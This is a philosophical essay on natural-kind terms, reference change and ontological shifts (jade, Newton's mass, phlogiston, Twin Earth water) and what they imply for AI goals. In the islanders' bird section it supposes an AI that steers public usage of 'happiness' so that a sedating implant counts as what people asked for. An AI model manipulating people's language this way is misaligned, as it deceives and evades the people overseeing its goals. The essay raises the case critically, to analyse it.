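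Slater accepts Boyd's clusters but argues that a mechanism is neither enough to make a kind nor always necessary. A thermostat is a mechanism for keeping a room at a steady temperature, but it won't do so if the wiring keeps failing. And a cluster can persist for a long time while natural selection is acting to divide it. If birds with very short or very long beaks do better than those in between, the species may eventually split, but for now a conservationist can rely on its members being alike. The philosopher Khalidi likewise denies that a causal mechanism always keeps a kind's properties in balance.

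On Slater's account, a kind's properties must have "cliquish stability", which means that a thing with several of the properties probably has most of the others. Suppose that Peg, Quinn, Ralph, Sarah and Tim are a clique. If someone sees Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall, Sarah and Tim are probably there too, however long the group stays.

This is a good account of what makes a kind useful for prediction, but it may not be enough for a goal. Slater judges stability by the needs of a particular science, so a conservationist can ignore changes that take a million years. But a powerful agent's own actions may break up a cluster. Smiling, feeling good and saying that life is going well tend to go together today, but a drug that produced only smiles would separate them. The agent couldn't tell from their past stability which of them people had meant by "happiness". Knowing the mechanism behind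 the cluster would at least help it predict when the properties would stop occurring together.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a statistical account of when one model's concepts will survive in another. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain what it observes. Take two observations, X1 and X2, and a latent variable L. Wentworth and Lorell call L a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

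- **Mediation:** X1 and X2 are independent given L. Once someone knows L, learning X1 tells them nothing more about X2.
- **Redundancy:** L can be recovered from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone.

Their standard example is temperature. Two well-separated portions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so measuring either one reveals it. Apart from the temperature, the motion of the molecules in one portion gives almost no information about the motion of those in the other. This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent, whose goal was to keep a region at a certain temperature.

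For a smaller example, suppose someone flips a fair coin and records the result as a hidden bit, 0 or 1. Two observations each contain this bit, along with some random digits of their own. The shared bit meets both conditions, but similar variables don't:

| Variable | Are the observations independent given it? | Can it be recovered from each alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The shared bit | Yes | Yes |
| The shared bit and X1's random digits | Yes | No |
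| A constant, such as 7 | No | Yes |

The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X1 and X2 but may explain them with different latent variables. If both agents' variables satisfy mediation, Alice can be sure that hers can be calculated from Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If Alice represents an agent's old model and Bob its new one, the theorem gives the condition under which an old concept is guaranteed to have a counterpart in the new model.

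Bob's variable accounts for everything that X1 and X2 have in common. That includes Alice's variable, which can be read from either observation, so Bob's variable must contain it. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use all of X1 as his variable, or all of X2, and Alice's variable can be calculated from each of these only if each observation reveals it by itself.

Now suppose that each observation misreads the shared bit 10% of the time, independently of the other. The true bit still meets the mediation condition, but neither observation reveals it with certainty. No other variable meets both requirements either, so the exact guarantee fails. Any combination of readings is possible, so only a constant can be recovered with certainty from either observation. But a constant doesn't explain why the readings agree 82% of the time, when independent readings would agree only half the time.

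Wentworth and Lorell show that a weaker guarantee still holds: the uncertainty about Alice's variable, given Bob's, is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In the example with misreadings, the mediation error is zero and each observation leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the shared bit, so the limit is 0.94 bits. This limit is almost useless, because the shared bit contains only 1 bit of information. But if each observation contained nine independent readings, a majority vote would be wrong less than once in 1,000 times, and the limit would fall to about 0.02 bits. Natural latents are therefore most plausible for things that leave many traces.

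The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is more worrying, because agents often change their world models to get better predictions. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the two chosen observations. A chemist in 1750 and a chemist today would expect much the same from a boiling kettle, even if they disagreed about what an electric current would do to the water. But approximate agreement may not be enough. According to an earlier post on the theorem, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, mixing a very small probability of some other hypothesis into an agent's predictions can undermine the result.

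The qua problem also returns, because someone has to choose the observations. Two drops from the same glass share their composition, temperature and saltiness. A natural latent has to include all three, since otherwise the drops would still have something unexplained in common. To isolate the composition, someone would have to compare drops of the same liquid that differed in other ways. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

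The choice of observations also determines whether the variable can distinguish H2O from XYZ on Twin Earth. An exact natural latent can be calculated from either observation alone, so if the observations include only what people could see and taste in 1750, H2O and XYZ produce the same value, and the variable captures the role of water. If the observations include the arrangement of the molecules, a single drop is enough to tell the two apart, and the variable can capture the realiser.

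### Which values could qualify?

Some things people value could come close to meeting these conditions. A person's lasting preferences are a good candidate, because their choices last year and this year should each give a similar picture of what they generally like, and may have little else in common. Wentworth and Lorell's biased die has the same structure, because the first 500 rolls and the next 500 give nearly the same estimate of the bias. Bodily health may also be a cluster kind, since the body has mechanisms that tend to keep strength, appetite and normal organ function together.

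Pain would meet both conditions only roughly. A person's face and heart rate can both show severe pain, but fear and exertion also affect both, so pain alone wouldn't explain everything the two signs share. Some people in pain show neither sign, and the conditions might fail for the patients who most need help.

Ownership and promises fit much worse, because they depend on history. Two banknotes can be physically identical even though one is stolen, so examining a note can't reveal whether its holder owns it. An agent could observe bank records too, but records can be forged, and a variable recovered from them might describe the records rather than the ownership. Fairness is difficult for a similar reason, because whether a division of money is fair can depend on who did the work and what they had agreed. Some philosophers think that moral goodness is a property cluster kind, a proposal that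 the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment was designed to challenge.

The theorem doesn't depend on whether anyone cares about the variable it picks out. Suppose data from each of two large hospital wards yields nearly the same estimate of how common an infection is in the city. The infection rate could then be an approximate natural latent across the wards. Which patients in a ward are infected would count as noise, because once an observer knows the rate, this tells them almost nothing more about the other ward. But a visitor whose mother is a patient there would care much more about whether she is infected than about the city's infection rate.

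## What happened in science when there were several hidden natures, or none?

Putnam accepted that the samples of a kind may not share one hidden nature. He noted that some diseases, such as tuberculosis, turned out to have a single cause, while the known cases of others shared only a cluster of symptoms. In 1975 doctors were still arguing about which sort multiple sclerosis was. If the liquids in lakes and wells had shared no important hidden properties, any liquid with enough of water's familiar properties would have counted as water.

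People who name a kind by pointing at samples are therefore assuming that the samples share a single hidden nature. That assumption held unusually well for water, but it failed in several other cases in the history of science.

### Jade

The word "jade" covers two minerals with the same unusual texture. Nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron, while jadeite contains sodium and aluminium. Putnam believed that Chinese speakers recognised no difference between them. He thought "water" would have worked like "jade" if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, and people would have said that there were two kinds of water. On this reading, the samples people called "jade" included both minerals, so the word covered both without anyone having to decide that it should.

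The philosopher Joseph LaPorte argued that this gets the history wrong. *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, Levy's review of LaPorte's book of the same name, explains that Chinese craftsmen had worked for thousands of years with nephrite alone. They knew it so well that when jadeite arrived, they saw at once that it was a different stone. After a period of debate, they called it jade anyway. This is close to a real Twin Earth, except that the speakers extended their word to the new substance. LaPorte concluded that the old word had been vague about a case nobody had yet encountered. The craftsmen could have refused to call jadeite jade, and they would have been no more right or wrong.

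According to Barnes (2018), the Chinese word *yu*, usually translated as "jade", traditionally meant beautiful stones worth carving into ritual objects and ornaments, and it has also covered many rocks besides nephrite and jadeite. Barnes reports that jadeite came into China from Burma after 1784. If *yu* had this broader meaning, it may never have referred to the hidden nature of nephrite, and it is not surprising that people also used it for jadeite.

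The European word "jade" was first applied to different samples from the Chinese word. *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle* (Hughes, Leelawatanasuk and colleagues, 2012) quotes Ian Hacking's account of its origin. Spanish colonists in the Americas named a local stone after the flank, because people used it for pains in the side, and "jade" descends from that name. The American stone was jadeite, but its Latin name, which meant a stone good for the kidneys, gave rise to "nephrite", the name of the other mineral. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour first showed that the bright green stones reaching Europe from China differed chemically from nephrite. Tracing each word back to its first samples leads to jadeite for the European word and mostly to nephrite for the Chinese one, though both words now cover both minerals.

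Levy doubts that jade refutes Kripke and Putnam. Chinese speakers distinguish the two stones at least sometimes, so calling both "jade" may be like calling koalas "bears". That objection seems fair, and LaPorte's examples of topaz and ruby are better. "Topaz" once applied only to a yellow stone, and people extended it to blue stones with basically the same microstructure. But after a similar discovery about rubies, they kept "ruby" for red stones and excluded stones of other colours with the same microstructure.

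In *Dwatery ocean*, Massimi (2012) argues that LaPorte overstates chemists' freedom to decide what a word for a kind refers to. Her reason is that such a word has to support predictions about new samples, and the alternative he imagines for heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) would not. She finds his argument stronger in biology, where rival schools classify animals by different principles.

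Suppose an agent's goal is to keep an imperial workshop supplied with jade, and in 1785 a merchant offers it jadeite. The agent has to find out what the workshop wants jade for. A carver who needs a tough stone with a fine polish might welcome jadeite, while someone replacing part of an ancient ritual set might not. More mineralogy won't help, because the agent may already know exactly how jadeite differs from the workshop's usual jade.

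### Newton's "mass"

Newton's word "mass" caused a different problem from "jade". Each piece of jade is one mineral or the other, but every object turned out to have both of the quantities that "mass" might have referred to.

In Newton's physics, a body's mass stays the same however fast it moves, and its momentum is its mass times its velocity. In Einstein's theory of relativity, no single quantity does both jobs. Rest mass doesn't change with speed, but multiplying it by velocity gives the wrong momentum. Relativistic mass gives the right momentum, but it grows with speed v:

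relativistic mass = rest mass ÷ √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light.

A body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms at 60% of the speed of light. At the speed of a cannonball, the two quantities differ by less than one part in a trillion, so nothing Newton measured could have determined which one his word "mass" referred to.

The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that Newton's "mass" had no single determinate referent. According to *Why the Debate Between Originalists and Evolutionists Rests on a Semantic Mistake* (Collins, 2011), Field held that the word referred partially to both rest mass and relativistic mass. On Field's account, what Newton said was true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. "The Earth has more mass than the Moon" is true on both. "A body's mass never changes with its speed" is true of rest mass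 but false of relativistic mass, so it was neither simply true nor simply false. Physicists now generally use "mass" for rest mass, but they adopted this as a convention rather than discovering that Newton had meant it all along.

An agent can often still act on a goal when a term in it turns out to be ambiguous. Suppose its goal is to keep a cargo's mass below 1,000 kilograms, and it later learns relativity, which distinguishes rest mass from relativistic mass. On a lorry the two are almost equal, so the distinction makes no practical difference. On a ship travelling at 60% of the speed of light, a cargo with a rest mass of 900 kilograms has a relativistic mass of 1,125 kilograms, so it meets the goal only if "mass" means rest mass. The agent can avoid having to choose a meaning by loading a rest mass of less than 800 kilograms, which keeps both masses below the limit.

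This caution means the agent gives up cargo that its designers might have been happy for it to carry. The approach also fails if no available action satisfies both readings. But it is better than treating the 900-kilogram cargo as half a success, which a method that averages over the possible translations could do.

### Phlogiston

Some words turn out to have no referent. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of phlogiston, a substance they thought was present in everything that burns. On this theory, a candle in a sealed jar went out because the air had absorbed as much phlogiston as it could hold. In fact, burning takes oxygen from the air. There is no phlogiston, just as there is no caloric, the fluid that chemists once identified with heat.

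Chemists had plenty of burning wood and rusting metal to point at as samples, and these do share an underlying process, a reaction with oxygen. But "phlogiston" was supposed to name a substance that leaves the burning thing, and this description was too far wrong for the word to refer to that reaction instead.

In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned brilliantly. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it was air that lacked its usual phlogiston and could therefore absorb more from the flame. The gas was oxygen. As a description, "dephlogisticated air" fits nothing, because air never contained phlogiston. Yet Priestley breathed the gas and reported that his chest felt light and easy afterwards, and it would be odd to deny that he was talking about the gas he had inhaled.

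Philip Kitcher proposed in 1978 that the referent of "dephlogisticated air" varied with the occasion. The term referred to oxygen when Priestley used it for the gas he had collected and breathed, and much of what he reported about that gas was true, but it referred to nothing when he used it for whatever remains after phlogiston leaves the air. Priestley had no reason to separate these two ways of fixing the term's referent because he thought they led to the same gas.

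An agent might inherit two instructions from Priestley's laboratory and then learn modern chemistry. The first is to give a patient dephlogisticated air, which it can do by supplying oxygen. The second is to draw the phlogiston out of a piece of charcoal without letting it burn, which it can't do because there is no phlogiston. It should report this and ask what the experiment was for, rather than extract the nearest available substance instead.

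To tell these cases apart, the agent needs to know what the speaker was dealing with at the time. If a glossary defined "dephlogisticated air" only as air without phlogiston, both instructions would seem equally impossible to carry out. Designers who want an agent's goals to survive this kind of discovery should therefore keep the original cases alongside the definition they drew from them.

### The islanders' bird

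In 1982 the philosopher Mark Wilson imagined islanders, cut off from the modern world, who use the word "bird" for the birds around them. One day a B-52 bomber lands on the island, and the islanders say that a silver bird has come down from the sky. They find out that it is a machine, but they go on calling it a bird and start to call terns and ibises "feathered birds".

Collins retells the story with Wilson's variation. If the bomber had crashed in the jungle unseen, the islanders would have found it on the ground and called it a great silver house. When they later learned that such things can fly, they would have distinguished flying houses from ordinary ones, and would never have called an aeroplane a bird. In each version they feel that they are using "bird" as they always have. But nothing about the islanders or their surroundings before the bomber came favours either version.

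Studying birds wouldn't settle what the word covered, because the question is which class of things to study. The same problem applies to real substances. Chemists in 1650 thought only gold dissolved in aqua regia, a strong mixture of acids. Platinum dissolves in it too, but chemists did not come across platinum until about 1750. Collins suggests that if they had found it a century earlier, they might have called it gold and kept doing so even after learning it was a separate element.

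Collins's solution is temporal externalism, the view that what a word means at one time can depend partly on how people use it later. On this view, "bird" applied to bombers all along if the islanders come to call bombers birds, and never applied to them otherwise. Either way, the islanders are right that their word has kept its meaning.

Collins argues that the view doesn't let the future change the past, because the dependence on later events isn't causal. The phrase "my final marriage" can pick out a particular marriage because of what happens afterwards, without those later events altering the wedding. He finds it harder to answer the objection that, on this view, speakers could not know what their own words mean. He replies that every externalist faces this objection, since Putnam could use the word "elm" without knowing how to recognise an elm. But Putnam could have asked a botanist,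 whereas nobody in 1650 could have asked a chemist from 1750. An agent that has to act today can't consult future experts either.

An AI could influence these later speakers, just as it could influence future theorists. Suppose that people ask an AI to make them happier, and it invents an implant that leaves its users calm and indifferent to almost everything. The public may come to call the effect a peaceful kind of happiness if the AI first offers the implant to people in mourning, but sedation if they first hear of it as a way to keep prisoners quiet. Like the islanders, people in both futures would believe that they were using "happiness" as before. Temporal externalism implies that they would be right in both, so by managing the publicity the AI could make almost any outcome count as what people had originally asked for.

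Collins accepts that words sometimes change their meaning. "Madagascar" named part of the African mainland until Marco Polo mistook it for the name of the island. To tell whether a word's meaning has changed, Collins relies on the judgement of informed speakers, which he treats as strong but not conclusive evidence. This works for "Madagascar" because Marco Polo had no influence over how people today judge whether its meaning changed. It gives no protection against an AI that has shaped both how people use a word and how they judge whether its meaning has changed.

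One could count only later usage that the AI had not influenced, but there may be very little of it if most people talk to the AI. It is safer to say that, until an aeroplane arrived, it was unsettled whether the islanders' word applied to aeroplanes. (Collins notes that Wilson's own solution was a variation on Field's.) On that view, the AI has a reason to stop before it releases the implant. It could give two groups of people all the facts, describing the implant to one group as a comfort for the bereaved and to the other as a means of control, and see whether they agree on what to call it. If their answer depends on the framing, the original request doesn't settle the matter, and people need to decide whether they want the implant at all.

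### Is water H2O?

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, doubted that the causal theory works even for water, which has so far served as the successful example. *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference* (Kuukkanen, 2010) sets out his objection. Ice and steam are also H2O, so something must be both H2O and liquid to be water in the ordinary sense. And if membership takes two properties, Kuhn asked, why not three or four? This brings back the question of which properties belong in the definition, which the causal theory was meant to avoid.

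Kuukkanen points out that Putnam's relation, *same liquid as*, already requires liquidity. A defender can also weaken "water is H2O" to mean only that whatever is water consists of H2O. This still excludes XYZ, but it doesn't tell an agent everything it needs to know, because steam also consists of H2O, and a town that ordered water would not be satisfied with steam.

Other critics point out that a glass of water contains more than identical H2O molecules. At room temperature, about two molecules in every billion are split into charged fragments, or ions, at any moment. The weak bonds between neighbouring molecules break and re-form in about a trillionth of a second. Paul Needham therefore suggests classifying substances by their large-scale behaviour, such as how they respond to heat and pressure, rather than by their microstructure. Michael Weisberg has argued that the everyday word "water"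 doesn't correspond exactly to any one category that chemists use. Hasok Chang points out that nineteenth-century chemists disagreed for decades about whether water's formula was HO or H2O, and did useful work with both.

Robin Hendry accepts that liquid water is a changing mixture but still defines it by its microstructure. According to McDowell, Hendry counts as water both individual H2O molecules and whatever substance they form when they come together and interact spontaneously. Joyce Havstad objects that this definition is too broad, because a spontaneous nuclear reaction could turn the molecules into neon and fluorine. Her own attempted definition lists four alternatives, one covering ten or more arrangements of bonded molecules.

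Havstad's nuclear example looks easy to exclude by allowing only chemical interactions. Water also still fits the comparison if its nature is complicated, because a complicated nature is still a nature. Hendry holds that two things can't belong to different chemical kinds without some microphysical difference between them, a principle Massimi endorses. This can be true even if no short formula captures the difference. An agent that took "H2O" to mean only intact molecules, and tried to purify a reservoir by removing every ion, would never finish, because new ions would keep forming. Its description of water would be too crude, but a better one would correct the mistake.

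It is harder to say which science should supply the description. McDowell draws on the philosopher Erik Curiel. In the theory of fluid flow, any liquid with the same density, viscosity and so on counts as the same fluid as water, while ice does not. In elementary chemistry, ice and water are the same substance. In particle physics, it is unclear whether "water" can be defined at all. Examples like these lead McDowell to doubt that a single notion of "same substance" holds across theories.

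Chemists can calculate water's viscosity, heat capacity and many other properties from its molecular make-up. According to Curiel, if another compound, such as Twin Earth's XYZ, shared all of those properties, quantum chemistry would have to be wrong. Kuhn thought that visitors to Twin Earth should report "Back to the drawing board!" rather than that "water" means XYZ there. McDowell adds that the visitors would also have lost their reason for thinking that composition determines whether two liquids are the same, and that there might then be no fact about what they ought to call XYZ. He sees this as a drawback of externalism without essentialism, which keeps the idea that the environment helps to fix meaning but gives up natures that are independent of human interests. The problem is worst for an agent undergoing ontological change, because it may have just abandoned the theory it used to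 judge what counted as "the same stuff".

Kuhn's best historical example is "planet". He accepted the causal theory for proper names, since astronomers can follow Mars from the old astronomy into the new. But before Copernicus the planets were the Moon, the Sun, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Afterwards the Sun and Moon no longer counted as planets, and the Earth did. Kuhn concluded that the word's referent had changed. Kuukkanen notes that this assumes a general word refers to the set of its members, which not everyone accepts. A causal theorist could reply that five of the seven samples do orbit the Sun, and that the other two were included by mistake, like pyrites in a heap of gold.

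That reply suits an astronomer who wanted to explain the motions of the heavens much better than it suits a calendar-maker. For a calendar-maker who used "planet" for the lights that move against the fixed stars, the Sun and Moon were the most useful planets. An agent that stopped tracking them after reading Copernicus would still use the word "planet", but it would no longer serve the calendar-maker's purpose.

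### Goals stated with such words

The cases of jade, mass, phlogiston and the islanders' bird would each leave an agent in a different position.

| Outcome | Case | What it means for a goal stated with the word |
|---|---|---|
| The samples, or later additions to them, have several natures | "Jade" covers nephrite and jadeite | The agent can tell the natures apart but can't discover which of them the goal covers. It has to ask what the thing was wanted for. |
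| Two candidates fit equally well, and no fact favours either | Newton's "mass" fits rest mass and relativistic mass | The agent can act where both readings agree. Where they conflict, it should look for an action that satisfies both, or ask. |
| The word has no referent, or has one only on some occasions | "Phlogiston" refers to nothing; "dephlogisticated air" sometimes refers to oxygen | The agent can carry out instructions that were about a real sample. It should report the others as empty and not substitute the nearest match. |
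| The referent depends on a later accident | The islanders call a bomber a "bird" or a "house" | The agent should treat the new case as unsettled and consult people before its own actions influence what they call it. |

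## Do people care about the hidden nature or about what it does?

Jade, mass and phlogiston caused trouble because scientists did not find a single nature behind each word. But an agent can also go wrong when it does find a single nature, because people may have valued the thing for some other reason. The agent can then keep the word's referent and still lose what people wanted, which is the most serious objection to using "water" as a model for values.

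### XYZ and heavy water

Suppose a spaceship from Earth lands on Twin Earth with empty tanks, and the crew tell their AI to fetch water. The AI finds a lake, but the liquid is XYZ rather than H2O. Following Putnam, it reports that the planet has no water and leaves the crew thirsty. On Putnam's account the AI has understood the word "water" correctly, but the crew wanted something to drink, and XYZ would have quenched their thirst.

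Heavy water causes the opposite problem. Its molecules contain deuterium, which has a neutron as well as a proton in its nucleus. Chemists classify elements by their number of protons, so deuterium is a form of hydrogen and heavy water is a form of H2O. A glass of it would not harm an adult, but large amounts are poisonous. Mammals become sterile when heavy water makes up about a quarter of their body water, and rats that drink nothing else die after about a week, when the proportion approaches a half. An AI that filled the crew's tanks with heavy water would kill them, even though it had supplied water.

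A defender of the comparison could answer that "water" refers only to the kind with ordinary hydrogen. That definition would need a limit on deuterium, which makes up about one of every 6,400 hydrogen atoms in tap water. The obvious way to set the limit is to ask how much deuterium people can safely drink, which is a question about what water does for them.

Heavy water is also a good reason not to ignore hidden natures. An AI that tested it by giving someone a single glass would have wrongly judged it safe. People can rarely list everything they rely on a substance to do, and a new sample with the same nature as the old ones will probably do the unlisted things too. An agent that knows only some of what people rely on a substance to do should therefore prefer the familiar substance to a substitute. This preference is only a precaution, with less to support it as the agent learns more about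 the substitute, and it doesn't mean the crew care about H2O for its own sake.

### Rings, paintings and friends

People care about what some things are, not only about what those things do. A widow who has lost her wedding ring doesn't want a brass copy, and she may not want another gold ring either. By contrast, an engineer who specifies gold for an electrical connector wants a metal that conducts well and doesn't corrode, and would happily use a cheaper one that did both.

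In 1937 a museum in Rotterdam acquired *The Supper at Emmaus* as a newly discovered Vermeer. In 1945 the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it. Although the picture looked the same as before, it was not the Vermeer the museum had wanted.

This isn't quite the kind of concern that the comparison with water needs. An atom-for-atom copy of a real Vermeer would have the same hidden nature as the original, and a collector would still want the canvas that Vermeer painted. The collector cares about its history. Kripke's account of names, which lead back to one individual, fits this better than his account of words for kinds. Friendship is similar. Most people would be horrified to learn that a perfect duplicate had replaced their friend overnight, however kind and funny the duplicate was. (The philosopher Mark Johnston has argued that people's concern for themselves is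 equally basic.)

One way to find out what someone cares about is to describe a substitute in full and see whether they still object. The crew would drink the XYZ without objecting, but the widow would turn down the replica. An agent can't learn this from samples alone, because a collection of rings and glasses of water doesn't show what their owners would have accepted instead. Designers who teach an agent a value through samples should therefore include some substitutes and label which ones people would accept.

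### Two plans

The difference matters most when a new realiser appears. Suppose that scientists find a brain state, A, in every human whose life is going well. (Nobody has found such a state.) Engineers then build minds in which a different state, B, does everything for its owners that A does for humans. An agent with the goal of promoting welfare has to choose between two plans:

| | Lives with A | Lives with B | Total if the realiser matters | Total if the role matters |
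|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Plan 2 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 140 |

An agent that values the realiser prefers Plan 1 by 40 lives, while one that values the role prefers Plan 2 by the same margin. Both may know everything about A and B, so more neuroscience wouldn't make them agree.

An agent could try to weight both answers by their probability. If it thinks there is a probability p that the role is what matters, Plan 2 is worth 60 + 80p, which is more than 100 when p is above one half. But this calculation, like Yudkowsky's about Friendliness, assumes that the question has a right answer.

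If the agent applies the causal theory, it will probably choose Plan 1, because all its samples of welfare are human and A is what they share. But this result depends on which minds existed when people learned the word. If minds with B had been around from the start, "welfare" would have covered both states, as Putnam thought "water" would cover XYZ if Earth had plenty of it. It is hard to believe that 80 lives should count for nothing because minds of their kind did not exist when the word was learned.

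When people talk about minds, they seem to care more about what a mental state does than about its hidden nature. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, retell a familiar argument about Martians who think much as humans do but are made of silicon, or have computers in their heads instead of brains. Most people would say that these Martians have beliefs and desires, even though they have no human brain states.

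But someone who values the role still has to say how much detail belongs in it. Horgan and Timmons imagine other Martians, who fit our common-sense understanding of beliefs and desires but whose minds follow slightly different laws from the ones a complete science of human psychology would contain. If the human laws were part of the role, these Martians would have no beliefs either, which seems just as parochial as insisting on neurons. A role can also be too loose. If welfare were whatever a system acts to increase, the score in a chess program would count as welfare. So two agents that both value the role could disagree about Plan 2 if B fills a loose version of the role but not a detailed one.

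### Two intensions

The philosophers David Chalmers and Frank Jackson developed a way to describe the meaning of a word like "water" in terms of both the substance's hidden nature and what it does. An intension is a rule that gives what a word picks out in each possible world. On the causal theory, "water" has one intension, which picks out H2O in every world. *To what do psychiatric diagnoses refer?* explains that this seems to leave something out, because a person can know that the drinkable liquid in rivers is water without knowing that it is H2O, and can make sense of the idea that chemists might have found it to be something else.

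Chalmers and Jackson therefore give "water" two intensions. In Chalmers's terms, the primary intension determines what "water" picks out in a world if that world turns out to be the actual one. The secondary intension determines what it picks out in other worlds once we fix which world is actual.

| If the actual lakes contain | In a world with H2O lakes, "water" applies to | In a world with XYZ lakes, "water" applies to |
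|---|---|---|
| H2O | the liquid in the lakes | nothing in the lakes |
| XYZ | nothing in the lakes | the liquid in the lakes |

The primary intension runs down the diagonal, from top left to bottom right, and always picks out the liquid in the lakes. Each row is a secondary intension, and it stays with one substance. (Kripke argued that pain doesn't come apart in this way, because whatever feels like pain is pain.)

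An agent finds out which row of the table it is in by investigating what its samples are made of. When it plans, it compares worlds along that row. This is the rigid rule, which protects the goal from later changes in how people talk. But it also means that an agent in the row for A gives no weight to B in any future, even if B does everything that people valued in A.

An agent that values the role can keep the same protection by using a fixed description of what water does for people now, such as quenching thirst and keeping them alive. XYZ would fit that description, but paint would not, even if people called it water. The two intensions make these options easier to state, but they don't determine which one an agent should use.

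### What people call "water"

Most philosophers have relied on their own judgement that XYZ isn't water, but psychologists have asked other people. In 1994 Barbara Malt had participants estimate how much H2O various liquids contain. *Water is and is not H2O* (Tobia, Newman and Knobe, 2020) reports that the participants put tea at 91% and salt water at 83%, although salt water is presumably water and tea is not. If H2O content determined what people call water, salt water should have had the higher estimate.

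The linguist Barbara Abbott replied that drinks like coffee are water, and that people just have a more useful name for them. Her reply preserves the view that "water" refers to H2O, but an agent that brought coffee to someone who had asked for water would still have failed to give them what they wanted.

Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated Malt's studies in Italy with laypeople and professional chemists. Groups of 20 to 26 people rated 47 kinds of water. Laypeople's ratings of how typical each kind was correlated at 0.87 with how central it was to human life, and were unrelated to estimates of its H2O content. The chemists' ratings were surprisingly similar. Centrality explained 65% of the variation in how typical they found each kind, and adding the H2O estimates raised this only to 67%. That may be partly because the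 chemists' H2O estimates varied so little, from about 85% to 99.5%.

Tobia and colleagues tested Putnam's case more directly. They gave 600 people online a story about something that did or didn't resemble water, gold or tigers, and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed a comprehension check. When the liquid seemed just like water but wasn't H2O, only 25% gave the standard philosophical answer that it isn't water, and 21% said that it is. The other 54% chose a longer statement, that it is water in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, not truly water at all. When the liquid didn't look like water and wasn't drinkable, 81% said simply that it wasn't water.

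The longer statement may have attracted people who were just unsure. In a second experiment, 182 people rated its two halves separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For the lookalikes, agreement averaged 4.73 that there is a sense in which the thing belongs to the kind and 4.39 that there is a sense in which it doesn't, both slightly above the midpoint of 4.

The most useful result for designers came from a third experiment, in which Tobia and colleagues gave 456 people a practical context for their judgments. Some read that a university had to provide students with water for a science test. Others read that a town banned people from making home pools of water without approval. Participants were more willing to count the lookalike as water under the town's rule than under the university's, and the pattern was similar for gold and tigers. The effect was small, but a similar one appeared among 193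 graduate students who judged whether genetically modified fish were salmon.

This makes sense if people interpret a rule by its purpose. A child can drown in XYZ, but a chemistry student can't use it to study H2O. In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon go further and argue that the meaning of a natural-kind word itself shifts with the conversation, sometimes following the causal theory and sometimes a description.

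Jussi Haukioja and co-authors have found mixed results. In three experiments in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), they found that people judge by both appearance and underlying nature, and that these judgements come in degrees, depending on how similar a new sample is to the standard ones. That could explain the lukewarm agreement in Tobia and colleagues' second experiment without assuming that "water" has two senses. A later study, *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), described newly discovered lookalikes to 600 people and used three sets of questions. The answers didn't fit the view that natural kind terms have two senses, and were consistent with the view that only underlying nature counts.

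The wording of the questions clearly matters. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, object to testing theories of reference by asking people for their intuitions at all, and prefer to study how people use the words. Their evidence suggests that one answer may not fit all kind terms.

We can't infer people's values from their answers to such questions, because the experiments tested how people classify things. Someone can deny that XYZ is water and still be happy to drink it.

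### Wanting whatever welfare is

Suppose Ana wants the best surgeon in the city to operate on her, and that surgeon is Dr Osei. If she wants whoever is best, she will switch when she learns that someone else is better, but if she wants Dr Osei, whom she has known for years, she won't. Philosophers call the first desire *de dicto* (Latin for "about what is said"), meaning a desire for whatever fits a description. They call the second *de re* ("about the thing"), meaning a desire for a particular thing, however anyone describes it.

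Michael Smith applied this distinction to morality in *The Moral Problem* (1994). When good people change their minds about what is right, they usually change what they are motivated to do. Smith rejected the explanation that they have a standing desire to do whatever is right. He argued that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their children and friends, and that someone who cared only about doing the right thing, whatever that was, would be making a fetish of morality.

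Smith's objection is convincing about people who have only the *de dicto* desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to involve. A father who feeds his daughter purely because it is right lacks direct concern for her. But the desire is useful alongside other concerns, because without it someone brought up to put family honour above everything may never have a reason to change.

An AI could have either kind of concern. Yudkowsky's design was *de dicto*, because its AI would pursue whatever "Friendliness" turned out to refer to. But a model trained with rewards for helping patients might come to care about the patients' relief itself or about whatever its trainers count as good, and it could earn the same rewards either way.

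The difference would show when people learned something new. An AI with a *de re* concern for state A would keep promoting A even if philosophers decided that "welfare" referred to nothing. That makes it dependable, but it would also keep favouring A after people explained that B matters just as much. An AI that wanted whatever welfare is would have a reason to listen to them.

However, the second AI still has to work out what "welfare" refers to. If it applies the causal theory to human samples, it will conclude that welfare is A and choose Plan 1, just like the AI that wanted A. Wanting "whatever welfare is" leaves an agent open to correction, but the agent could still end up pursuing something people never cared about because the word refers to it. It would be better for the agent to want whatever makes welfare worth caring about, though people would then have to help it find out what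 that is.

### Moral Twin Earth

Evaluative words may not work like "water". Horgan and Timmons argued this with a thought experiment against philosophers such as Boyd, who think that "good" refers to whatever natural property regulates people's use of it. In the version in Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, people on Earth use "good" for actions that produce the most happiness, while people on Moral Twin Earth use it for actions they could will everyone to perform. Both groups use the word to decide what to do and to criticise those who act otherwise. If "good" worked like "water", it would refer to a different property on each planet. An Earthling who called it good to kill one innocent person to save many, and a Twin Earthling who denied this, could then both be right. But they seem to disagree, which suggests that the meaning of "good" depends on its role in guiding action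 and not on the property that regulates its use.

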